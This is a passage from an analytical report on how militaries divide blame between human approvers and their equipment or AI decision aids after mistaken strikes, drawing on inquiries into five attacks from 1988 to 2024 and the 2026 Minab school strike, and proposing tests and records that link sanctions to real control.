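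An army that has learned from Horizon could make the opposite mistake and blame the aid for everything. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records investigate failures to improve the system and do not treat individual blame as the main remedy. But if investigators stopped examining individual conduct, the 20 approvers who never pick up the phone would keep their posts while engineers searched for a fault in an aid that had marked every doubtful nomination correctly.

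## Who was punished after five mistaken attacks

Armed forces had to divide blame between officers and their equipment long before they had modern AI. Five mistaken attacks between 1988 and 2024, four American and one Israeli, provide a baseline for how militaries do this. None of the attacks depended on modern AI, but in each, someone fired or approved firing because of a wrong identification, and an official inquiry then looked for the reasons.

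### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

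The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and directs the ship's weapons. Its tapes recorded what the sensors detected and what many operators did at their consoles, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare what the crew believed with the recorded data. His findings and his superiors' comments appear in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

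| | What the crew reported | What the data showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A military signal associated with F-14s | Only a signal that civilian aircraft also use |
| Altitude | Descending as it came near | Climbing throughout, to nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Route | Turning into an attack position | Inside its assigned air corridor, just over three nautical miles from the centre line |

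The military signal probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment did not follow a moving target automatically. He left it aimed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground could have answered during that time.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously rejected whatever did not fit. Fogarty also thought he might have confused range with altitude. The crew's memories were also unreliable. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which also went into the ship's report, but the airliner was at that height only as it fell after the missiles had hit it.

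Captain Will Rogers, who turned the firing key, had the formal power to hold fire and some real authority to use it. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had told his superiors he meant to shoot. When one officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But he had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, so he relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the readout on his own console.

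Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data, but he found no negligence by anyone in the navy and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had acted correctly given what he knew, but sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for the letter to be withdrawn, and the defense secretary agreed. Crowe argued that the officer was not culpable and that the publicity would turn a private letter meant to teach him something into a public punishment.

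The two men also disagreed about how much the officer's mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and was close enough to attack. If Crowe was right, the officer was careless, but a correct report would probably not have saved the airliner. Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, so the question of responsibility also includes the decisions that took the ship there.

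The officer received more blame in the newspapers than in his file. Before the Pentagon released the report, The Press' *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (1988) repeated another newspaper's story that the cause was human error, not a major malfunction in Aegis, and that one unidentified officer received most of the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* later named him as Lustig. He had some control over the error, since he could have looked down at his console, but the newspapers presented him as the person who failed while the system worked.

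Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended redesigning its displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. He and Fogarty both wanted altitude shown on the large screens. Aegis measured the altitude correctly but did not show it where the captain was looking. Like the autopilot of Air France 447, it worked as designed and still contributed to a disaster.

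### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. An AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to warn the pilots about other aircraft, friendly or hostile.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, later reviewed the military's inquiries. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, and that their equipment received identification signals from the helicopters for several minutes. Yet when the fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts, nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. The helicopter crews could not hear the conversation because they were on another radio frequency.

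The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically, then each flew past them once. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, but assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because of where they were. He fired one missile and told the wingman to fire another.

The fighter pilots had much more opportunity to hold their fire than Captain Rogers did. The officer directing the day's flights from the ground told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. The wingman said in hindsight that they should have made another pass. Their orders also required them to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who could have stopped them. He overheard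 part of the exchange but did not expect them to fire so soon.

A week earlier, another officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an interception, and they had at first ignored him. The task force commander thought afterwards that rivalry with F-16 pilots had contributed to the haste on 14 April, when two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. But the two F-15 pilots gave other reasons for their decisions. The lead pilot, for example, said he was worried about ground fire if he flew low to get a better look.

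The Air Force's accident board blamed a chain of events. It began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's failure to say that he had not identified the helicopters himself. GAO considered the investigation extensive but found three problems in the report:

- It did not discuss the fighter pilots' duty to contact the airborne command element.
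- It repeated a former commander's inaccurate statement that the command element had no authority to make decisions.
- The board's president wrongly concluded that the helicopters' use of an incorrect identification code had kept the fighters from receiving a reply.

The first two drew attention away from people who could have prevented the shooting, and the third put part of the blame on the dead helicopter crews. None of this changed the board's basic account of the cause, but GAO thought a fuller report might have influenced the disciplinary decisions.

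The Air Force investigated 14 officers and tried one, Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS senior director, who supervised the controllers. A court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty. The wingman was charged with dereliction and negligent homicide, but the military judge who examined the charges recommended dismissing them. The judge thought that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered his request for confirmation, and that this relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters. The lead pilot, who had made the first identification and fired first, faced no charges. He testified at the wingman's hearing under immunity that barred prosecutors from using that testimony against him.

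The officer who reviewed the AWACS crew's conduct advised against homicide charges because the pilots' mistake was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen. The AWACS officers therefore avoided the gravest charge, yet one of them, Wang, was the only person to stand trial. His crew had information that could have prevented the attack, and he could have made sure that someone passed it on, but he had neither made the identification nor fired.

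Of the other 13 officers, one received a reprimand as formal punishment, nine received administrative letters and three received nothing. The two fighter pilots were among those reprimanded. The brigadier general in charge of the task force received a letter of admonition and was moved to a post without a command.

In August 1995, 16 months after the shooting and six days after a congressional hearing on it, the Air Force chief of staff found that some officers' performance evaluations did not mention their failures. He wrote critical letters about seven officers. He also disqualified the two pilots from flying for three years and barred three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. The three included Wang, despite his acquittal, and an officer who had been a second lieutenant at the time of the shooting.

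The military also made large changes to the system. Within a day it began adding the helicopters' flight times to the daily orders. It later gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. By August 1996 the number of AWACS crews had grown from 28 to 40. One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes behind the shooting. Even so, an Air Force task force concluded that the incident did not point to a larger problem in the service, and named two crew failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the fighter pilots, as contributing causes.

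### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to The Hill, the intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away, and the military's investigators concluded that nobody involved knew they were attacking a hospital. MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

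According to the investigation, a series of failures left the crew without that list. The gunship had taken off early, without its normal briefing, and its link for sending video and messages had failed. The crew then left their planned position because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From their new position, the coordinates they had received pointed to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description of the target and chose the hospital.

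The American special forces commander who authorised the attack could see neither building and relied on what his Afghan partners had described. He could have demanded better confirmation before giving permission. The crew had another chance to notice the mistake when the gunship moved back and its sensors lined up with the intended target, but they kept the hospital as their target. Staff at headquarters received the coordinates of the building the crew was about to attack and could have compared them with the no-strike list, but nobody realised in time that they were the hospital's. UPI (2016) reports that the crew stopped firing about 30 minutes into the attack, when personnel realised they had the wrong location.

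General Joseph Votel, by then the head of Central Command, blamed failures of communications and equipment as well as human error, made worse by the stress of combat, according to the Pentagon news report *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016). The military disciplined 16 people, although Devitt counts 12. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) lists one officer suspended from command, seven letters of reprimand, six people sent to counselling and two sent for retraining. Unnamed officials told the Anchorage Daily News (2016) that the 16 included a two-star general, the gunship's crew and special forces personnel.

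Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators found some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not find that anyone had committed a war crime. No one faced criminal charges. The Defense Department rejected calls for an independent inquiry, according to RFE/RL.

The military spread blame more widely after Kunduz than in the other American cases, and at least one general received some of it. The published list groups people by sanction, not by what each did, so an outsider cannot tell whether the heaviest penalties went to the people with the most control, or whether the staff who had the no-strike list were punished more or less severely than the crew who did not have it. The military's remedies included retraining in the rules of engagement and having crews load protected sites into their aircraft's systems before take-off.

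### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces had intelligence that a white Toyota might carry the next bomb.

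The team controlling the drone watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. Once they had connected it with the threat, they interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, and containers that probably held water as explosives. They had far more time to question their first assumption than Captain Rogers had, or than the fighter pilots over Iraq took. But the final decision still felt urgent because they believed they had to act before the car reached the airport.

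The military first defended the strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then found errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the missile launch. Said thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child, although viewers who know where to look can see the child. He concluded that nobody had broken the law and left any discipline to commanders.

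He recommended assigning people to challenge the team's assumptions before a strike, sharing information better within the team and checking more carefully for civilians. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one. A Pentagon spokesman described a breakdown in process, not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, had publicly taken full responsibility in September. This was a clear example of role responsibility, and it had no formal consequences for him. The Pentagon did not publicly identify anyone who should have improved the process before the strike.

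### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone attacked three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a food charity, as they left a warehouse in Gaza. It killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the people directing the drone.

Those people had seen at least one armed man on a truck in the convoy and had taken him for a Hamas fighter. They then assumed gunmen had moved into the cars. The military said the charity's logos on the car roofs were not visible to the drone's camera in the dark. After the first missile hit, survivors moved to a second car, and the drone fired on that car and then on a third.

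The officers who approved the attack were mistaken about who was in the cars, as the captain in the drone-report example was about her building. But they could have stopped after the first missile. The military's own inquiry, published four days after the attack, found mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and violations of its operating procedures. Even if missing information excuses an officer for thinking that an aid car belongs to Hamas, he is still to blame for breaking rules meant for that kind of doubt.

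The military dismissed two officers from their posts, a major who coordinated the brigade's fire support and a reserve colonel who was the brigade's chief of staff. It reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the major general in charge of Southern Command, the last for his overall responsibility. It also announced better coordination with aid organisations and vehicle markings that drones could see at night.

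Australia, which had lost a citizen in the attack, sent its own adviser, retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin. He found that the Israeli military had not knowingly attacked the charity and that the main causes were mistaken identification, poor decisions and serious failures to follow procedures. His conclusions support the inquiry's account, although he depended heavily on the military's cooperation.

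### Where the blame went

The table compares the five cases. The control described is that of the people who approved or released the weapons.

| Attack | Control | Sanctions | Rank of those sanctioned | Changes ordered or recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Could hold fire, but under attack and with less than four minutes | None, after the withdrawal of one letter of censure | None (the letter went to a lieutenant commander) | Altitude on large screens, better identification equipment, training |
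| Black Hawks, 1994 | Could look again or ask for guidance, with no immediate threat | One trial and acquittal, one formal punishment, nine letters, later bans on flying or control work | Second lieutenant to brigadier general | Flight times in orders, shared radios, more AWACS crews |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Could seek confirmation, but lacked the no-strike list and a working data link | 16 people suspended, reprimanded, counselled or retrained | Up to a two-star general, with most ranks unpublished | Protected sites loaded before take-off, retraining |
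| Kabul, 2021 | Eight hours to question the identification, but an apparently urgent threat | None | None | People to challenge assumptions, better information sharing, checks for civilians |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Could stop between missiles, but lacked the convoy's details | Two dismissals and three reprimands | Major to major general | Better coordination, markings visible at night |

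Blame most closely matched control in the case of the aid convoy. Two officers lost their posts over an attack that broke the rules, and three of their superiors received lesser sanctions. That does not settle whether dismissal was enough for seven deaths, and the victims' families could reasonably want a criminal trial as well.

Blame was most concentrated after the Black Hawk shooting, when the Air Force court-martialed only one officer, who had neither identified the helicopters nor fired at them. The letters and flying bans spread blame more fairly, but many came later and drew less attention than the court-martial. In the Vincennes case, blame also nearly fell on one person, though the punishment would have been milder. Without Crowe's intervention, the only sanction for 290 deaths would have been a letter to an officer who ranked between the petty officer and the captain.

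Said may have been right that nobody committed a crime in the Kabul strike, but the Pentagon did not reprimand or remove anyone either. The lack of sanctions in the Vincennes case is easier to defend than in Kabul, at least for Rogers, because he was under attack and his crew had given him false information. That defense is weaker for the officer who could have checked the altitude at a glance.

In four of the cases, the armed forces already had information that might have prevented the attack. The Vincennes had the correct altitude on its consoles, the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, headquarters had the hospital on its list and the Israeli military had the convoy's plans. Some approvers could have obtained this information more easily than others. Rogers's officer needed only to look at his console, whereas the gunship's crew had a broken link. What each person deserves depends more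 on this difference than on the number of dead, but the published sanctions do not consistently reflect it.

The cases also suggest that blaming people does not always hide faults in the system. After the Black Hawk shooting, the military punished officers and made hundreds of corrections. After Kabul, it punished nobody but still recommended changes. Sparing individuals does not guarantee that anyone will fix the process. But each of these attacks was conspicuous enough to attract senior investigators. An error that kills a few people in a place no journalist visits may lead to a quiet reprimand or no inquiry at all.

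These five cases cannot establish that armies punish approvers after three in five mistaken attacks, or that they usually protect generals. The cases were chosen for this report, all five became famous, and four come from one country. The heaviest sanctions followed attacks that killed American soldiers, allied officers or foreign aid workers, while nobody was punished for killing the Iranian airliner's passengers or the Ahmadi family. That could reflect whose deaths create political pressure, but the approvers also differed in the time they had, the threats they faced and the rules they broke. Separating these explanations would require a list of mistaken attacks that includes unpublicized ones.

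## What blame after an incident shows about an approver's authority

An officer who had real authority over a mistaken strike and misused it could receive the same reprimand as one who only approved a decision that a machine had framed. Yet when an army reprimands the officer who approved such a strike, people tend to conclude that she was in charge of it. This seems natural because armies are supposed to punish people for what they controlled. The conclusion also suits a ministry that has promised to keep a human in charge.

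### Blame without control

Some blame comes with rank. General McKenzie took full responsibility for the Kabul strike as head of Central Command, but that doesn't show whether he could have recognised Ahmadi's trips as errands. Politics can also affect when people are blamed. In August 1995, the Air Force chief of staff grounded the two F-15 pilots six days after a congressional hearing on the Black Hawk shooting. The hearing may not have caused the grounding, but the 16 months since the shooting had not changed how much control the pilots had when it happened.

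People who are easy to see also attract blame. After the Uber crash in Tempe, Elish writes, websites and television channels looped two video clips, one of the road and one of the safety driver glancing down. Coverage soon began to focus on the driver as the cause, although people at Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, and there was no footage of that decision.

Some legal rules assign responsibility regardless of how much control a person had. In 1969 a New Jersey motorist, Milton Packin, contested a speeding ticket by arguing that his cruise control had been driving. The court held that a motorist who hands the car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is no less responsible if the device fails. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of accountability for autopilots and cruise control, discusses this ruling. The rule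 is sensible for public roads, and Packin could presumably have braked. But it would also apply to a driver whose device had failed, so a conviction under it doesn't show how much control the driver had.

Under other rules, blame depends on what was at stake. In a 1978 British case, Lord Denning ruled that some jobs demand such skill, and failure in them has such serious consequences, that a single failure can justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, calls this a "hang them all" judgement. Every pilot makes mistakes, so by this standard every pilot should eventually be dismissed.

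Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, goes further and argues that people always construct culpability afterwards, by choosing one description of what happened, rather than finding it in the act itself. He therefore thinks it matters most who has the power to choose. His example is a British surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The same deaths could also show that the country integrates foreign doctors badly, that nobody regularly checks surgeons' skills, or that the hospital was short of junior staff.

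Dekker is right that investigators can describe one event in many ways, but that doesn't mean an approver's authority depends on the description. The captain's terminal either could reach the drone report over the network or it couldn't, and that was settled before anyone wrote an inquiry. If Dekker is right about blame, that is all the more reason to look for such facts directly instead of inferring them from a reprimand.

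### What the blame is worth as evidence

Blame is still some evidence of an approver's authority if approvers with real authority are blamed more often than those without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people approved mistaken strikes, of whom 100 had real authority and 100 only ratified automated decisions. Their armies blame 80 of the first group and 60 of the second. Inquiries order changes only to software or data in 20 of the first group's cases and 60 of the second's.

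| What outsiders learn | Approvers with real authority | Approvers who only ratified | Share with real authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The army blamed the approver | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| The inquiry changed only software or data | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Both | 16 | 36 | 31% |

Someone who starts with a 50 per cent estimate that an approver had real authority should raise it only to 57 per cent after learning that the approver was blamed, because most approvers without authority are blamed too. Learning only of the remedy would lower the estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. The last row assumes that blame and remedy occur independently within each group. In practice the same investigators often decide both, so outsiders should be cautious about counting them as separate evidence.

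Blame would be much stronger evidence of real authority if armies rarely blamed people who had only ratified decisions. If they blamed 10 of the hundred who only ratified, instead of 60, 89 per cent of those blamed would have had real authority. Nobody has measured these rates for military approvers. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since participants in Beckers and colleagues' study recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent a crash but held the driver just as responsible.

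The probability that a blamed approver had real authority also depends on how common such authority was among approvers. If only one in ten had it, blame would raise the probability from 10 to 13 per cent. An observer should therefore start with what was known about the post before the strike, such as how long approvers had to decide and how often they refused.

### Whether the inquiry names an action that was open

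A reprimand for "failing to exercise due care" doesn't specify what the officer should have done. If it specifies that the depot officer noticed there were no vehicles but did not call the intelligence desk, outsiders can ask whether she had a telephone, whether anyone would have answered and whether two minutes was long enough. A named action is therefore better evidence of an officer's authority than the blame itself.

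Porter and colleagues suggest criteria for whether a duty suits a role. Whoever assigns the duty should state it clearly and make sure it fits the context. The person should be able to perform it with the abilities and support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A duty to verify every nomination is not achievable if the officer has no source besides the aid, and it may conflict with an order to clear the queue by dawn.

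The action also has to be one that could have changed the outcome. If Admiral Crowe was right to doubt that the altitude report was decisive, the air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have corrected that one report but had little authority over the attack.

The best counter-example is a commander who could have rejected the decision aid before it entered service. Suppose a colonel approves a strike in 30 seconds from a screen that shows only a score. Investigators can't name anything useful he could have done in that time. But much earlier, his analysts had told him that the screen showed too little, and he could have refused to take the aid into service. The army is right to sanction him for accepting a system he should have refused, because he had real authority over whether his headquarters used it. An inquiry that instead faults him for misjudging the strike blames him for a decision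 over which he had almost no authority.

Investigators may also leave out an action that someone could have taken. The GAO found that the Air Force's report on the Black Hawk shootdown did not discuss the fighter pilots' duty to contact the airborne command element. A report that names an action the approver could have taken is therefore stronger evidence about the approver's authority than a report that names none.

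### Whether a comparable officer would have done the same

Reason recommends the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has similar qualifications and experience. They ask whether the replacement would have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. Johnston holds that if the answer is "probably not", the person is one of the system's victims, and blaming them only obscures the system's faults. Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake.

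The test is useful because it compares the officer with real people in her position rather than with an ideal officer. If every other trained officer would also have approved the captain's nomination, replacing her with one of them would not have saved the building.

When an officer does worse than her peers, investigators using Reason's scheme ask whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the difference before deciding whether she is to blame. If so, Reason classes the mistake as a system-induced error, and otherwise as possible negligence. He treats a knowing breach of procedure separately and asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct.

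Hospitals use the substitution test today. NHS England's *Being fair tool* is for the rare cases where a review of a patient safety incident raises concerns about one person's conduct, and it begins with this test. If staff with comparable experience would have acted the same way, the review normally goes back to examining the system. If they would not, or nobody is sure, managers ask whether the person received the same training as colleagues, whether they themselves have considered the person's background, and whether supervision was normal. The tool makes an exception where concerns about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice continue.

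But the substitution test was designed to judge blame, and an officer with plenty of authority can pass it. Suppose nine in ten majors never open the tab with the drone reports. A replacement would probably have left it closed too, so the major passes. The captain also passes, although only the major could have opened the reports. Passing shows that an officer acted typically, and investigators still have to find out whether the typical officer was careless or was unable to act differently.

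Asking whether a replacement would probably have approved raises another difficulty. Suppose 20 comparable officers see a bad nomination, and 14 approve it while six refuse. The original officer passes, because a replacement would probably have approved it too. Yet the six refusals may show that the screen contained grounds for doubt. To find out, the army would have to test the same officers on sound nominations. If they also refuse 30 per cent of those, the six had not detected anything wrong with the bad one.

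The result also depends on whom investigators ask. According to *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, professional groups may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* warns that the belief that competent professionals should not make mistakes shifts attention from the system to individuals. An officer who believes this will say he would have spotted the error, particularly if he already knows that children died.

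### Whether sanction and remedy fall on the same thing

Suppose the army reprimands the depot officer for carelessness and then changes only the weight the aid gives to old records. It has blamed her conduct for the strike but made a repair that fits only if the aid was the cause. If the army thought a more careful officer would have stopped the strike, it should also have done something about how officers check.

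The repairs an army makes after an incident usually deserve more weight as evidence than the reprimands it issues, because it spends money on repairs in the hope of preventing another disaster, while a letter in someone's file costs almost nothing. Reason observes that "blame and train" may leave an organization no safer, but it lets people see the organization doing something and draws attention away from the organization as a whole.

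A software fix after an incident doesn't rule out real human fault. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Fogarty and Crowe both wanted altitude shown on the large screens, although the air-warfare officer could have read it on his own console. An army may decide that it is easier to change a display than to make every tired officer check his console. If the major's army changed the screen so that nobody could approve a strike without opening the drone report, that would be a good fix, but the major would still have had real authority to open the report himself.

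The opposite mismatch also occurs. An army that can't afford to replace a bad decision aid may retrain its officers instead, which will make it look as if the officers were at fault.

Dekker gives a deeper reason for caution. He thinks how people describe a failure determines the remedy, so they punish someone if they call it a crime and retrain someone if they call it a training problem. A retrained officer may therefore show only that the investigators saw the strike as a training problem from the beginning. A mismatch between sanction and remedy is more informative than a match, because it suggests that the people who assigned the blame understood the strike differently from those who had to prevent another.

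### Whether approvers get credit when the system succeeds

If an approver really decides which strikes go ahead, she should get some of the credit for the good ones. Elish and Hwang found that people in American aviation often praised the machine and blamed the human. In 1947 a military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, and *Time* magazine reported that its "Brain" did the work while the crew played cards and read books. As autopilots improved, responsibility for accidents stayed mainly with pilots.

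In one case, a small aeroplane crashed in turbulence behind a large jet. The court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and blamed the pilot for not using it. In another, a manufacturer was not held liable for an unguarded switch because its manual had warned about accidental operation. Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot is normally responsible whether he uses the autopilot, declines to use it, uses it wrongly or acts on false information from it, and they note that this suits everyone except the pilot.

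The record is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. A court of appeals upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer when there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, and an airline lost on appeal after a faulty autopilot injured a passenger. The pilot in the turbulence case could have switched the autopilot on, so blaming him may have been fair, however much reporters admired the autopilot. The praise came mostly from journalists and advertisers, and the blame from judges and investigators, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves.

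It is more telling when the same institution credits the system for successes and blames the human approver for a failure. For example, a ministry might tell parliament that its decision aid found 900 enemy positions, then announce that a human made the decision when the next strike hits a clinic, even though the same officer approved all 901 targets. If she checked the last nomination exactly as she had checked the others, her role was the same each time, and the ministry's two accounts of it can't both be true.

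She may, however, have acted differently the last time. If she usually telephoned the intelligence desk but skipped the call that night, the ministry could be right to blame her for the clinic and still have given her too little credit for the rest. A lack of credit is also weak evidence about an approver's authority. Her best work may be refusing bad targets, which never makes the news, and armies have reasons to keep her name secret. Credit can also go to people who did little, since generals are praised for victories and blamed for defeats because of their rank.

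### Whether investigators examined the people upstream

Investigators who interview only the approver will find only the approver's mistakes. Other people maintained the data, set the pace of strikes and decided how many analysts there would be. The investigators' conclusion about the approver deserves more trust if they also questioned these people and established what each could have done. Reason's method includes this step because he expects a large accident to involve several unsafe acts and wants investigators to judge each one separately, whoever committed it.

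Outsiders can learn more about the quality of an inquiry than about the approver from how widely the inquiry looked. A thorough inquiry into the major's strike might criticise the analyst who put the building on the list and still conclude that the major could have stopped the strike. A narrow inquiry can also be right. If an officer dismissed a flashing warning that the target was on the no-strike list, investigators don't need to interview the personnel department to know that he could have stopped the strike.

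A wide inquiry does not guarantee fair sanctions. The one after the Black Hawk shooting was followed by only one court-martial. But if investigators never questioned the people who controlled data, tempo and staffing, they may have found the approver responsible only because they looked at nobody else.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

Kunduz comes closest to satisfying these tests. The commander who authorised the attack could have asked for better confirmation, and the finding that some personnel broke the rules of engagement implies they could have followed them. Those sanctioned included a two-star general, and the remedies covered people as well as data. This suggests that at least some of those involved had real authority, limited by the missing no-strike list and the broken data link. But the published list of sanctions doesn't show which penalty was for which action, and there is no published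 comparison with what another crew would have done.

Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike, but that doesn't show that nobody had authority. The team had eight hours to question its belief about the white Toyota. Lieutenant General Said came close to applying the substitution test when he judged that someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. That helps excuse the team's failure in the last two minutes, but not in the hours before. His proposal to assign people to challenge assumptions fits the decision to treat the strike as a breakdown in process, but it would also fit a team that could have challenged its own assumptions and didn't. The public record doesn't show whether a different team would have challenged them, or whether Said examined the people who had set up the strike team's procedures.

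The evidence is thinnest for Minab, in southern Iran, where two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blamed many small failures, including outdated intelligence, rushed planning, too few civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. This suggests that investigators did look at data, tempo and staffing. But the officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon's report was still unpublished in late September.

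The facts made public so far could fit either the captain's case or the major's. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. An approver who could not reach that system would resemble the captain. But commercial satellite images had shown the school's own walls and a football field for years, and an approver with access to such images and time to look would be more like the major. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven, the AI-enabled platform they used for targeting, to catch outdated intelligence. A replacement might have expected the same, but nobody has published what the approver saw or believed.

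The remedy is equally hard to interpret. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that its software was at fault but later gave it the ability to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. This change resembles the software remedy in the invented example but differs from it because the supplier made the change and the Pentagon has not published its own list of corrections. A company may also add a safeguard to keep a customer without accepting that the old version caused the deaths.

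No one outside the investigation can yet say whether the sanctions, if there are any, will match the remedies. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review, although investigators had already interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings that month. A UN-backed mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime at Minab, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding concerns a state and does not establish what any one officer could have done. Even if the Pentagon announced that it had reprimanded whoever approved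 the strike, outsiders would still not know whether that person could have found out that the building was a school.

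## Records and inquiries that connect blame to control

To determine whether the person who approved the Minab strike could have found out that the building was a school, investigators need to know what was on that person's screen, how long the approval took and which sources the terminal could access. A log that records only a name, a time and an approval doesn't include this information.

### What the approver could see

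Longo gives a civilian example of what such a log leaves out. A swarm of drones surveys a disaster and assigns each injured person an urgency category and a confidence score. Prototypes of this kind struggle with movement, blood, dirt and skin tone, and in one study drone-based estimates of heart rate failed in a third of recordings. A single score does not show these weaknesses. The log shows that the operator approved the category, but not how uncertain that category was or what the operator could have known, so if something goes wrong, the record makes the operator look responsible.

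Even an accurate log can strengthen a moral crumple zone if it records only one person's decision. The staff who left drone reports off the captain's display made that choice long before the strike, so the file for that night doesn't include it, and the captain has only her own testimony to show what she could not see.

A fuller record would contain:

- the screen as the approver saw it, with the age of every image and database entry
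- how long the nomination was open and how many others were waiting
- what she opened, whom she called and any objection she made
- warnings that the aid generated but the display left out

Investigators need a record of hidden warnings because a system can detect a problem without clearly displaying it, as happened on Air France 447. A decision aid might likewise calculate that an address is six years old but never display its age. Even a record that included hidden warnings would miss reports on networks the terminal could not reach, so investigators would also have to search the army's other databases.

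Recording the approver in more detail, and no one else, could make matters worse by focusing attention on her, as the video of the safety driver did after the Tempe crash. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, which means investigators can follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions that produced it. Builders of physical systems often keep a design history file for this purpose. Software tools save every version of the code automatically, but teams usually keep haphazard records, or none, of why they changed a goal. For a decision aid, the file should name the people who set the target threshold, chose the data and fixed the time limit.

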